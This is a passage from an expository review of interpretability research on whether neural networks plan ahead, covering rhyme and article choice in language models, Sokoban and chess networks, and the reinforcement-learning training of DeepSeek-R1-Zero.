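The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions, because the researchers define planning differently. Maar and colleagues find it everywhere because they accept a representation of the rhyme's sound that affects the line. Nainani and colleagues require a representation of the exact word, and Hanna and Ameisen require the earlier words to lead to the rhyme. A model that stores the rhyme's sound and selects a matching word at the end of the line could meet only the first of these criteria.

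Remembering the rhyme sound is much easier than planning a word. The sound is already in the first line, so the model only has to keep it or look back for it. To plan "rabbit", the model has to choose it from many rhyming words, check that it can fit the subject and then work out a line that leads to it. The sound rules out most endings without determining the word, much as a compass bearing in the taxi model rules out most streets without determining the destination.

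In an appendix, Maar and colleagues compared steering towards a specific word with steering towards a rhyme sound. After a first line ending in "tight", they tried to make the second line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. The two words rhyme, so steering towards the sound wouldn't be enough. They could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when they switched between rhyme sounds. They suggest that planning specific words may develop only in larger models, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku may do it better for this reason.

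Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B barely uses the line break, while the much smaller Gemma2 9B does use it. The models also differ in training text and design, and nobody has shown which difference matters. The studies also used different methods. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished word and traced back its causes, which is a good way to find a plan for that word. No one has done this for a whole line in an open model as large as Gemma-3-27B, where the rhyme information moves to the line break and a planned word would be most likely.

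The evidence that a language model chose a word and then wrote a line towards it comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The interventions on that model are convincing, but the detailed analysis covers only one couplet. The best-supported account of the open models is that they keep track of the rhyme's sound and mostly choose the word late. All of these models are small or old by late 2026, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

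### What couplets reveal about the order of learning

None of these studies follows one model through training, so they provide little evidence about whether models learn to improvise before they learn to plan. Comparing finished models, from Gemma-2-2B to Claude, doesn't show the order in which any one model learned the two skills.

The closest evidence on how planning develops during training comes from comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Maar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions rhyme better and generally score higher on measures of planning. Nainani and colleagues made a similar comparison on short programming tasks. In one task, Gemma-2-2B wrote a comma in a sorting command because the command would need the number 1 a few tokens later to sort by the second item. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket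 instead and the program failed. The base model also planned on such tasks, but less successfully, which suggests that instruction tuning improved an ability that pretraining had already produced. The comparison doesn't show what came before that ability during pretraining.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may learn heuristics first because backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent a later word and also know how to prepare for it in each kind of sentence, so it may learn to plan only after simpler ways of reducing its prediction error stop helping. Pretraining also does little to teach it to prepare well. If a model reading a poem fails to predict the words that lead up to "rabbit", the correct words still appear in its input before it has to predict the rhyme. It never has to finish a line that it set up badly, whereas it would in reinforcement learning on its own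 writing. This hypothesis is plausible, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't test it on checkpoints.

The circuit in the fully trained Claude shows one way planning can depend on heuristics. The candidates "rabbit" and "habit" come from an association between a sound and the words that share it. An improvising model uses the same kind of rule at the end of the line, but Claude applies it at the line break, before writing the second line, and uses the result to guide what it writes. A model could learn to plan couplets by applying an existing rhyming rule earlier. Testing this would require following a model as it learns to rhyme and checking whether the features that first choose the word at the end of the line later choose it at the line break.

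## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun: planning and model size

Whether to write "a" or "an" depends on the word that follows. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the article should be "an" if the noun is "accountant" and "a" if it is "bookkeeper". A language model writes the article first, so it can choose reliably only if it already represents the noun. This is the shortest plan that fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because only one token, the article, comes before the planned word.

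A model can also do fairly well with the heuristic of always writing "a", because "a" is much more common than "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested the models on 458 descriptions of professions and other nouns, which the language model Claude 4 Sonnet generated and the researchers checked by hand. Of these, 353 call for "a", so the heuristic would get 77% right. They put a completed example, such as one ending in "is a biologist", before each description to show the model that an article should come next.

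All the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested wrote "a" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, wrote "a" every time, even in sentences that needed "an". The 4-billion and 8-billion models sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed. Of the five models whose circuits they examined, only the 14-billion model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it.

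When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the smallest models usually produced the expected noun, so not knowing the noun wasn't the main reason small models struggled. However, supplying "an" narrows the choice of noun, which makes the task somewhat easier.

### Features for a noun the model hasn't written

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the model has written the article. These features activate others that favour writing "accountant", which in turn activate features that favour "an".

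To test this on many sentences, Hanna and Ameisen used a program to find planning features among those active at the last word of the prompt. A feature qualified if it raised the score of the expected noun or if that noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The researchers then set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

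Zeroing the features made "an" less likely in sentences that needed it, and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, which often got these sentences wrong on their own. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". So even the 14-billion model seems to write "a" by default and to use the coming noun mainly to override that default. Similarly, in the transformer that learned to trace variables, the general procedure took over only where the early heuristic would fail.

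The 4-billion and 8-billion models had many planning features active when they correctly wrote "an", but far fewer when they failed. The two smallest models rarely had any active, and the 14-billion model had many in both cases. So the middle-sized models can use the upcoming noun to choose an article, but they often don't represent the noun strongly enough before they write the article.

### Is it a plan or a stored phrase?

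The planning features for a noun like "accountant" work largely through other features, such as those for "an". A simpler explanation would be that they raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together and the model represents them in similar ways. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features again but held all the model's other features at their original values. The benefit mostly disappeared, and boosting now lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

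One of the intermediate steps may involve sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that the part of a noun's representation encoding its first sound affects the choice between "a" and "an". The paper proposes that a model predicts the noun and then uses its sound to choose the article, much as a speaker does.

Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, so writing "an" only begins that word. Hanna and Ameisen answer this with a different task, in which a prompt describes five dogs, four of which leave, and the model has to continue from "Now there". The right continuation is "is 1", which is much less likely to be a stored phrase. The smallest models calculated the number correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion or more weights always chose the right verb. Zeroing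 or boosting the planning features again changed the choice in the expected direction, but only where the right verb was "is".

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models the wrong verb. The small models still produced the right number, but the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to fit the verb. After "is", they tended to write 1 even when more than one animal was left. The larger models keep later words consistent with earlier ones, so a wrong verb more often leads them to a wrong answer.

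The link from "accountant" to "an" is a simple rule. It counts as planning because the model applies it to a word it expects to write rather than one already in the text. The baby in Turner and Pope's story learns a rule of this kind when it turns round because it predicts that this will bring juice into view. The rule for articles also seems to depend on context. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

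### Planning starts at different sizes for different tasks

The threshold of 14 billion weights applies only to the choice between "a" and "an", since 8 billion were enough for "is" and "are". In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, none of the models chose the less common "la" in more than 60% of the sentences that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features there, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

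They also tried ten Chinese sentences that need a measure word, which works like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and has to suit the noun after it. They replaced the features for one sentence's noun with those for another's. This switched the measure word to the expected one in about 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

Planning in ordinary prose is even harder. When Hanna and Ameisen steered models toward a chosen word in children's stories, larger models more often prepared for it, for instance by writing "had a recurring" before "dream", but even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom did.

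A much smaller model can plan when it writes code. Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, on 60 short programming problems that its instruction-tuned version could solve. One problem was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When the model was about to write the first bracket, a feature for the "2" in the last factor was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a function that called itself instead of using the formula, and the function failed the tests.

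The same model improvised on other problems, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. Nainani and colleagues left some cases undecided, including those where the supposedly planned word was already in the prompt, because the model might have been attending to that word rather than planning it.

Hanna and Ameisen expect a model to learn to plan separately for each task, and sooner for tasks that are common, simple and important for reducing its prediction error. If they are right, the idea that models learn heuristics before planning has to be tested task by task, because a model may already plan when it chooses "a" or "an" but not yet when it writes rhymes.

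The type of training matters too. Base Qwen-3 models with at least 1.7 billion weights wrote "an" correctly slightly more often than the instruction-tuned versions, so pretraining alone can produce this kind of planning. But only the instruction-tuned models learned to write "is" reliably in the counting task, even though the base models could work out the number. Hanna and Ameisen think the two tasks differ because the sentences testing "a" or "an" resemble pretraining text, while instruction tuning puts more emphasis on mathematics.

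### Predicting a response before the model writes it

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report much more extensive planning in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They trained probes on models' activations at the end of a prompt, before the models had written any of the response. The probes predicted the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the final answer to a multiple-choice question, whether the model would answer correctly and whether it would judge a statement accurately. The probes beat a random baseline on the choices and judgements, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the actual values. They worked better on larger models within each model family. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt.

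Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe predicted the animal fairly well in some models, including Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used. Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether this information affected the story by replacing all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a story that had led to a different animal. That animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original animal usually stayed.

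The probe may have picked up clues from the story itself. A story set by a pond makes a duck more likely, and a model can use that clue when it reaches the animal, without having chosen one in advance. The words before the animal were also not very specific to it. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but the description would fit a cat just as well. The experiment doesn't rule out planning, because a plan spread over several positions in the prompt might survive a change to only one of them. Ma and Rui call information "planning-compatible" if it could support a plan but a probe alone can't show that the model uses it.

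Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for plans for whole paragraphs. They count any decodable information about later text as planning, though they acknowledge that a powerful probe might infer a plan that isn't there. In one method that avoids training a probe, they copied the activations at a paragraph break into the same model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. The resulting text resembled the real next paragraph slightly less than what the model wrote when given that paragraph's first five tokens.

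In Gemma-2-9B, this information appeared late. The model wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, and the researchers applied the same method at different tokens near the break between them. Text generated from activations just before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break. The model seems to represent mainly the current paragraph until it reaches the break.

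### How far ahead, and how many routes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a model's activations carry information, without training a probe to predict a chosen property. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and calculated the mutual information between the codes for the prompt and those for later tokens:

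I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a,b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. The result is zero if knowing one code doesn't help you predict the other.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks. When a model continued sentences from an invented grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens, but much more of it remained when a model had to find a route between two points in a network. On short routes, the activations before the answer carried more information about the second stop than about the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal.

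Each network had two correct routes and a decoy. When routes were short, the activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model didn't give as about the decoy. When routes were longer, they carried 1.45 times as much. A model that represents two possible routes is closer to the driver reading a map than a model that represents only its next noun is. But the measurements don't show that the model compared the routes before choosing, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They also didn't measure how far ahead models plan in ordinary text.

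### Information about later words as a by-product

A model's activations can contain information about later words even if the model does nothing to prepare for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways that information can get there. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is no use for the next token in order to help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and some of this turns out to be useful later.

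Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the prediction error at position j, the training program adjusts the weights using the sum

Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ for all i ≤ j

The terms with i = j improve the current prediction. The terms with i < j improve a later prediction by changing what the model computes at an earlier position. Wu, Morris and Levine trained "myopic" models without the i < j terms.

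A model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, had an average error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, where the error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had an error of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of using earlier tokens, so breadcrumbs explain most of the useful information that such a small model stores.

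Models can pre-cache when a task demands it. On an artificial task that required advance computation, ordinary training removed nearly all the error, while myopic models did little better than one that always answered zero. On natural text, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion weights, which is some evidence that larger models prepare more for later tokens. The larger models were already pretrained before this experiment, so it doesn't show when they learned to do this.

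The by-product explanation is a serious problem for claims based on probes, but not for the experiments on "a" and "an". A feature for "accountant" helps immediately, because the model needs it to choose "an". A myopic model could therefore learn this from its error on "an" alone. Backward planning uses a later word to choose the present one, whereas pre-caching does work that doesn't help with the present word. A model that does little pre-caching may therefore still plan backwards.

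### Why planning might come late

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model might learn simpler ways of reducing its error first, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose one token in 40 is "a" or "an", and one in eight of these is "an". A model that correctly predicts when an article comes next, but uses only these frequencies to choose between "a" and "an", has an average error of about 0.38 per article. Choosing perfectly would reduce its error by less than 0.01 per token, averaged over the whole text. The small GPT-2 model's total error is 3.28 per token. Many other improvements would reduce the error more, and most wouldn't require the model to predict a noun and connect it to an article.

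As with rhymes, pretraining may also weaken the pressure to plan because it always gives the model the correct previous tokens, a method called teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that in some tasks teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to look ahead at all.

They gave models a list of connections that formed a star, with several separate paths leading out from a central point. The model had to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one of these paths. Only the first step is difficult, because it depends on which path reaches the goal. During training, the model sees each correct step before predicting the next, so it can get the later steps right by following the connections outward.

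The models learned this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the later steps are easy, only the first step can train the model to look ahead. To find that step, the model has to trace the whole path back from the goal, and getting part of that procedure right brings almost no improvement. With five paths, the trained models chose the right one about a fifth of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers started them on a random path, the models almost always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

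The task itself wasn't too hard. Performance rose sharply when the researchers reversed the answers so that the models wrote the path from the goal back to the centre. Some models also learned to solve the easier graphs in the original direction when they couldn't see the correct earlier steps during training.

Here a heuristic comes first and prevents planning from developing, because it removes the errors from which the model could have learned to plan. In the story of the baby and the juice, by contrast, the early reflex brings rewards that help the baby learn to plan. The result therefore supports the claim that heuristics come first but counts against the claim that planning grows out of them.

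For articles the problem is milder, because the model has to predict "an" and pretraining penalises it directly for getting that wrong.

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, provide evidence that the training method matters as well as model size. They trained models to run several steps ahead in their activations before choosing certain tokens, and to predict several later tokens from those steps. This raised accuracy on full Sudoku puzzles from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding blank tokens, which give a model extra computation without the training to look ahead, left accuracy at 12.5%. The gain on mazes was much smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

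### From model size to training time

The smallest Qwen-3 models use only the rule "write a", the middle ones combine it with weak planning, and the 14-billion-parameter model reliably overrides it. If larger models resemble later stages of training, a single model might go through the same sequence, learning the heuristic before it learns to plan. Michaelov and colleagues found that models of different sizes go through similar phases during pretraining, which makes this more plausible.

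But size is an unreliable stand-in for training time. In Song and Ye's experiments on grokking, small networks tended to find the general rule before memorising the examples, while large ones memorised first. A small language model may also lack the capacity to plan which article to use, however long it trains. In that case, its preference for "a" wouldn't show that the 14-billion-parameter model ever went through the same stage.

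No published study appears to have tracked latent planning across a model's training checkpoints, which would give direct evidence of whether heuristics come before planning. The checkpoints are available. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 from each of nine open models, with up to 13 billion weights, to examine the order in which skills emerge.

Researchers could test checkpoints like these on the "a"/"an" sentences and separately test whether each one can supply the noun. If the heuristic comes first, there should be a period when a model can supply "accountant" after "an" but still writes "a" when it has to choose the article. If it starts choosing "an" as soon as it can supply the noun, it probably relied on the heuristic only because it couldn't supply the noun before.

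## Sokoban and chess networks: learned look-ahead and learned habits of play

Researchers have looked for planning in training checkpoints of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, which they haven't yet done for a language model. Neither this network nor Leela Chess Zero, a chess network studied in similar ways, is a language model, but both are useful here because planning is easier to define in a game. The rules fix what each move does, and researchers can check whether a network's activations represent the moves it will make later. Both networks also learn to win, unlike Othello-GPT, which only predicts legal moves.

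### An agent trained only by reward

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid of walls and floor, pushing four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. They trained it for 250 million steps with a model-free method, which made moves more likely when they brought more reward than the agent had predicted. The agent had no search program, no built-in model of what its moves would do, and no separate part for learning such a model.

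The agent's design comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which proposed training a flexible network with ordinary reinforcement learning and letting it learn to plan. The network has three layers, and each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, with each run called a tick. The memory carries over between ticks and between moves, so the agent can keep working on a problem. Each layer updates a square mainly from that square and its neighbours, which suits a game where boxes move one square at a time.

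### Reading, watching and editing its plans

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result.

The researchers first trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe could use only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. In the middle layer, the probes found at least 91% of the later pushes in each direction, and at least 90% of the pushes they predicted happened. Probes given the board itself, including the eight surrounding squares, found only about a third of the pushes. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed a route from each box to a target. Probes for "the move three steps from now" did only slightly better with the agent's activations than with the board,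 so the agent doesn't seem to store its plan as an ordered list of moves.

Next, the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of each level, which gave it 15 extra ticks. As the ticks passed, its decoded plan matched its later actions more closely. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. The agent changed some routes that couldn't work. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut it off from another box, but a few ticks later it planned a longer way round. In other levels, it planned to send two boxes to the same target and then redirected one. The researchers built these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that the agent can reject a bad route, but not how often it does.

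Finally, the researchers edited the plans. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally chose the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where that route began. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time when they edited its own path, and 56% to 81% of the time when they edited a box's path. Random edits of the same size worked at most 34% of the time. In the examples they decoded, the rest of the plan changed to fit the edit, which suggests that the edits changed the plan and not just the next move.

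### How simple rules build a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a similar agent constructs its plans. Some of the numbers the agent stores for each square have a plain meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right". If that number is high on one square, connections in the network raise the same number on the next square to the right, which extends the route. Weaker connections let the route turn. Walls and other obstacles lower the numbers, and the low values spread back along a blocked route, erasing its last steps so that another route can form. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

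Erasing what the agent had stored in these numbers lowered the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the rest of its memory. The plan-carrying numbers outnumber the rest, but erasing a random selection of them as large as the rest still lowered the share by 41.3%. The researchers then made the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, which allowed an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

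The connections encode which square a push leads to, so the agent had learned part of T from reward alone. Each connection is a simple local rule that is often wrong, since many routes can't continue straight ahead. The rules produce a good plan only in combination, much as Othello-GPT's narrow rules together produce an accurate representation of the board. A planner can therefore consist of parts that look like heuristics. But nobody has shown that these rules determined the agent's moves on their own earlier in training, which would have to be true if its planning was built out of heuristics.

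Researchers disagree about whether the agent compares plans by their value. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) looked for an internal score for each plan and didn't find one. It concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and pick the best. The 2025 analysis did find competing routes, but the comparison between them is crude. The strength of a route doesn't reflect its length, even though every step reduces the reward. Instead, the planner uses a sensible heuristic. It tends to choose the first route that connects a box to a target, which is usually the shorter one because shorter routes take fewer ticks to connect.

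### Plans appear early, but greedy moves remain

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each. The plan representations largely formed during this first fifth of training and improved only a little afterwards. The agent also began to solve extra medium-difficulty levels after standing still for five steps, and it solved more of them at checkpoints with clearer plans. This correlation alone would be weak evidence, because many abilities improve together early in training, but it fits the editing experiments.

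Skill at harder puzzles took much longer to develop. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained their agent for 2 billion steps, and most of the benefit from waiting before acting appeared within the first 70 million. At 100 million steps, the agent solved 95.4% of ordinary levels but only 47.9% of medium ones. By the end of training, it solved 99.3% and 76.6%. The agent therefore learned to plan before it had mastered the game with heuristics.

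A short heuristic stage could still have come first. Neither team reports testing the earliest checkpoints for simple rules, such as pushing a box onto an adjacent target. The rewards make such a rule likely, because an untrained agent will push a single box onto a target by accident long before it finishes a level.

The trained agent still follows something like that rule. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels when it could move immediately, but most of them when it had to wait first. Editing its plan could also make it solve them without waiting. The agent apparently makes the greedy push because it acts before its plan accounts for the far end of the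 corridor.

The agent partly makes up for this by using extra steps to plan, which it learned to do through reward. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles.

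After about 200 million steps, the benefit from waiting held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the agent was learning better heuristics for when to think. If they are right, some heuristics developed after planning and helped the agent use it.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Its policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, and a search uses these probabilities to decide which lines of play to explore. Researchers turn the search off to find out whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it represents at each square.

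Leela's policy learns from the search, not directly from winning. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain, the engine plays against itself, and its search visits a move more often the better it looks. If the search visits move a N(a) times, training adjusts the network's probability p(a) to reduce

L = −Σ π(a) log p(a), where π(a) = N(a) / Σ N(b)

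Here π(a) is move a's share of all visits. A separate output learns to predict the game's result, and the search uses these predictions to judge positions.

The Sokoban agent had to discover planning, whereas Leela's policy learns to copy the results of a search that already looks ahead. Leela's training is closer to the imitation that Schmied describes in people. But the policy is trained only on how often the search visited each move, not on which lines it examined, so it still has to develop its own way of reaching the same answers.

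Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, provided the first evidence that Leela's network looks ahead when choosing a move. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version fails. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't seen the rook move. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

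For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered the network's choice, then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In one middle layer, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, copying the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

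One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this single link reduced the log odds by over 1.5, far more than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together did. A probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

These results apply to difficult tactical puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

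*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low but better than for an untrained network, and the network's look-ahead seems to reach its limit near there. In puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares in one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it looks ahead along more than one line.

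The mechanism varied greatly with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Changing the activations for the opponent's replies had little direct effect, though probes could decode those replies. A search program applies the same procedure to every position, and its choice of move depends heavily on the opponent's possible replies. Leela's network may instead have several specialised forms of look-ahead, each for a familiar kind of attack.

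### When caution overrides the right move

Sandmann and colleagues read out the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first after a middle layer but not after the last. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. In all of them, the network strongly favoured each of the player's later winning moves when given the moves before it.

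The network still showed look-ahead in these puzzles. The third move's destination again had an outsized effect, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. The network's prediction of the game's result favoured the correct move in 97% of cases.

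Leela's training doesn't favor this caution in such positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Positions like these probably never came up in training, so the network seems to have carried over a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games.

To test this explanation, they steered the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change in one late layer, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their account, but probably overstates how many solutions caution had suppressed. In a broader set of puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that the original network hadn't solved at any layer. Attacking moves tend to be correct in puzzles, so making the network more aggressive helps even when no layer had favoured the right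 answer.

### Is this a habit beating a plan?

When Leela makes this mistake, the network represents a solution to the problem, but then a tendency that usually works determines its move.

These experiments can't show whether Leela's caution is a habit in the animal researchers' sense, because nobody has changed the value of winning for Leela. Sandmann and colleagues measured that caution by how each move would affect the king's safety and the threats on the board, so it isn't a fixed response to a particular situation. A preference for moves with safe results looks more like short-sighted judgement than like a habit of turning left at a landmark.

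The Sokoban agent makes its greedy push because it acts before its plan is ready, so waiting helps. Leela's network fails differently, by finding the winning move and then rejecting it. Turning the search program back on solves many of the puzzles where this happens, because the search can follow the sacrifice far enough to show that it works.

In Leela's network, heuristics act both before and after look-ahead. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured greedy captures, a later layer favoured checks, and the final layers favoured the correct sacrifice. Across many positions, the preference for safety grows in the last layers, and 63% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the final MLP. But none of these chess studies followed the network through training, so they can't show whether it learned caution or look-ahead first.

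### Whether reward is enough

The Sokoban agent shows that a network can learn to plan from reward, without a planner to copy or a built-in model of the game. It is less clear how far this extends, because the agent's design matches the layout of the board and it had hundreds of millions of steps to learn from. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without memory, and preliminary signs of it in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent could learn to plan in any environment.

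The agent's plans formed so early that its history supports at most a brief heuristics-first stage. Testing each of the first 50 checkpoints on the corridor levels, and on levels that need only a single obvious push, would show whether the greedy push came before the plans. Researchers could also test whether planning depended on the greedy push by training another agent without the point for each box, so that only finishing a level earned a reward. If planning needs simple successes to build on, as the story of the baby and the juice suggests, that agent should learn to plan much later or not at all. A late start alone wouldn't show that planning needs those successes, because removing the points would also leave the agent with far less reward to learn from.

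## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: did reinforcement learning create deliberate reasoning?

The Sokoban agent learned to plan from reward alone, starting from random weights. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a comparable experiment on a language model already trained on trillions of words. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a base model by RL on problems with checkable answers, using no worked examples of reasoning. *Nature* published a later version of the paper that September.

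The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote long solutions in which it checked its work and changed its approach. Much of the later evidence suggests that base models can already reason this way, and that RL mostly makes them do it more often and at better moments. If RL created this behaviour, language models would seem to be a good example of learning heuristics first, with quick, patterned answers coming from pretraining and deliberate reasoning from RL.

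### Reward without worked examples

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In the prompt, the researchers asked it to think through the problem before answering and to mark where each part began and ended, but they didn't tell it how to think. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the marks properly, but didn't score the reasoning. It checked answers to mathematics problems against stored solutions and ran code on test cases.

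The training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, that answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes every token in the correct answers a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely. To keep the changes small, the method stops pushing an answer's probability further once it has changed by more than a set factor. It also penalizes large drift from a reference copy of the model, which the researchers replaced every 400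 steps.

A rare success has a large effect: if only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If none is correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, the same limit that the baby in Turner and Pope's story faces. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a useless remark in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

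### Longer answers and an "aha moment"

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. The average answer also grew steadily longer.

The paper's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of the model. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues also counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that the model used them five to seven times as often as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became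 much more common after step 8,000.

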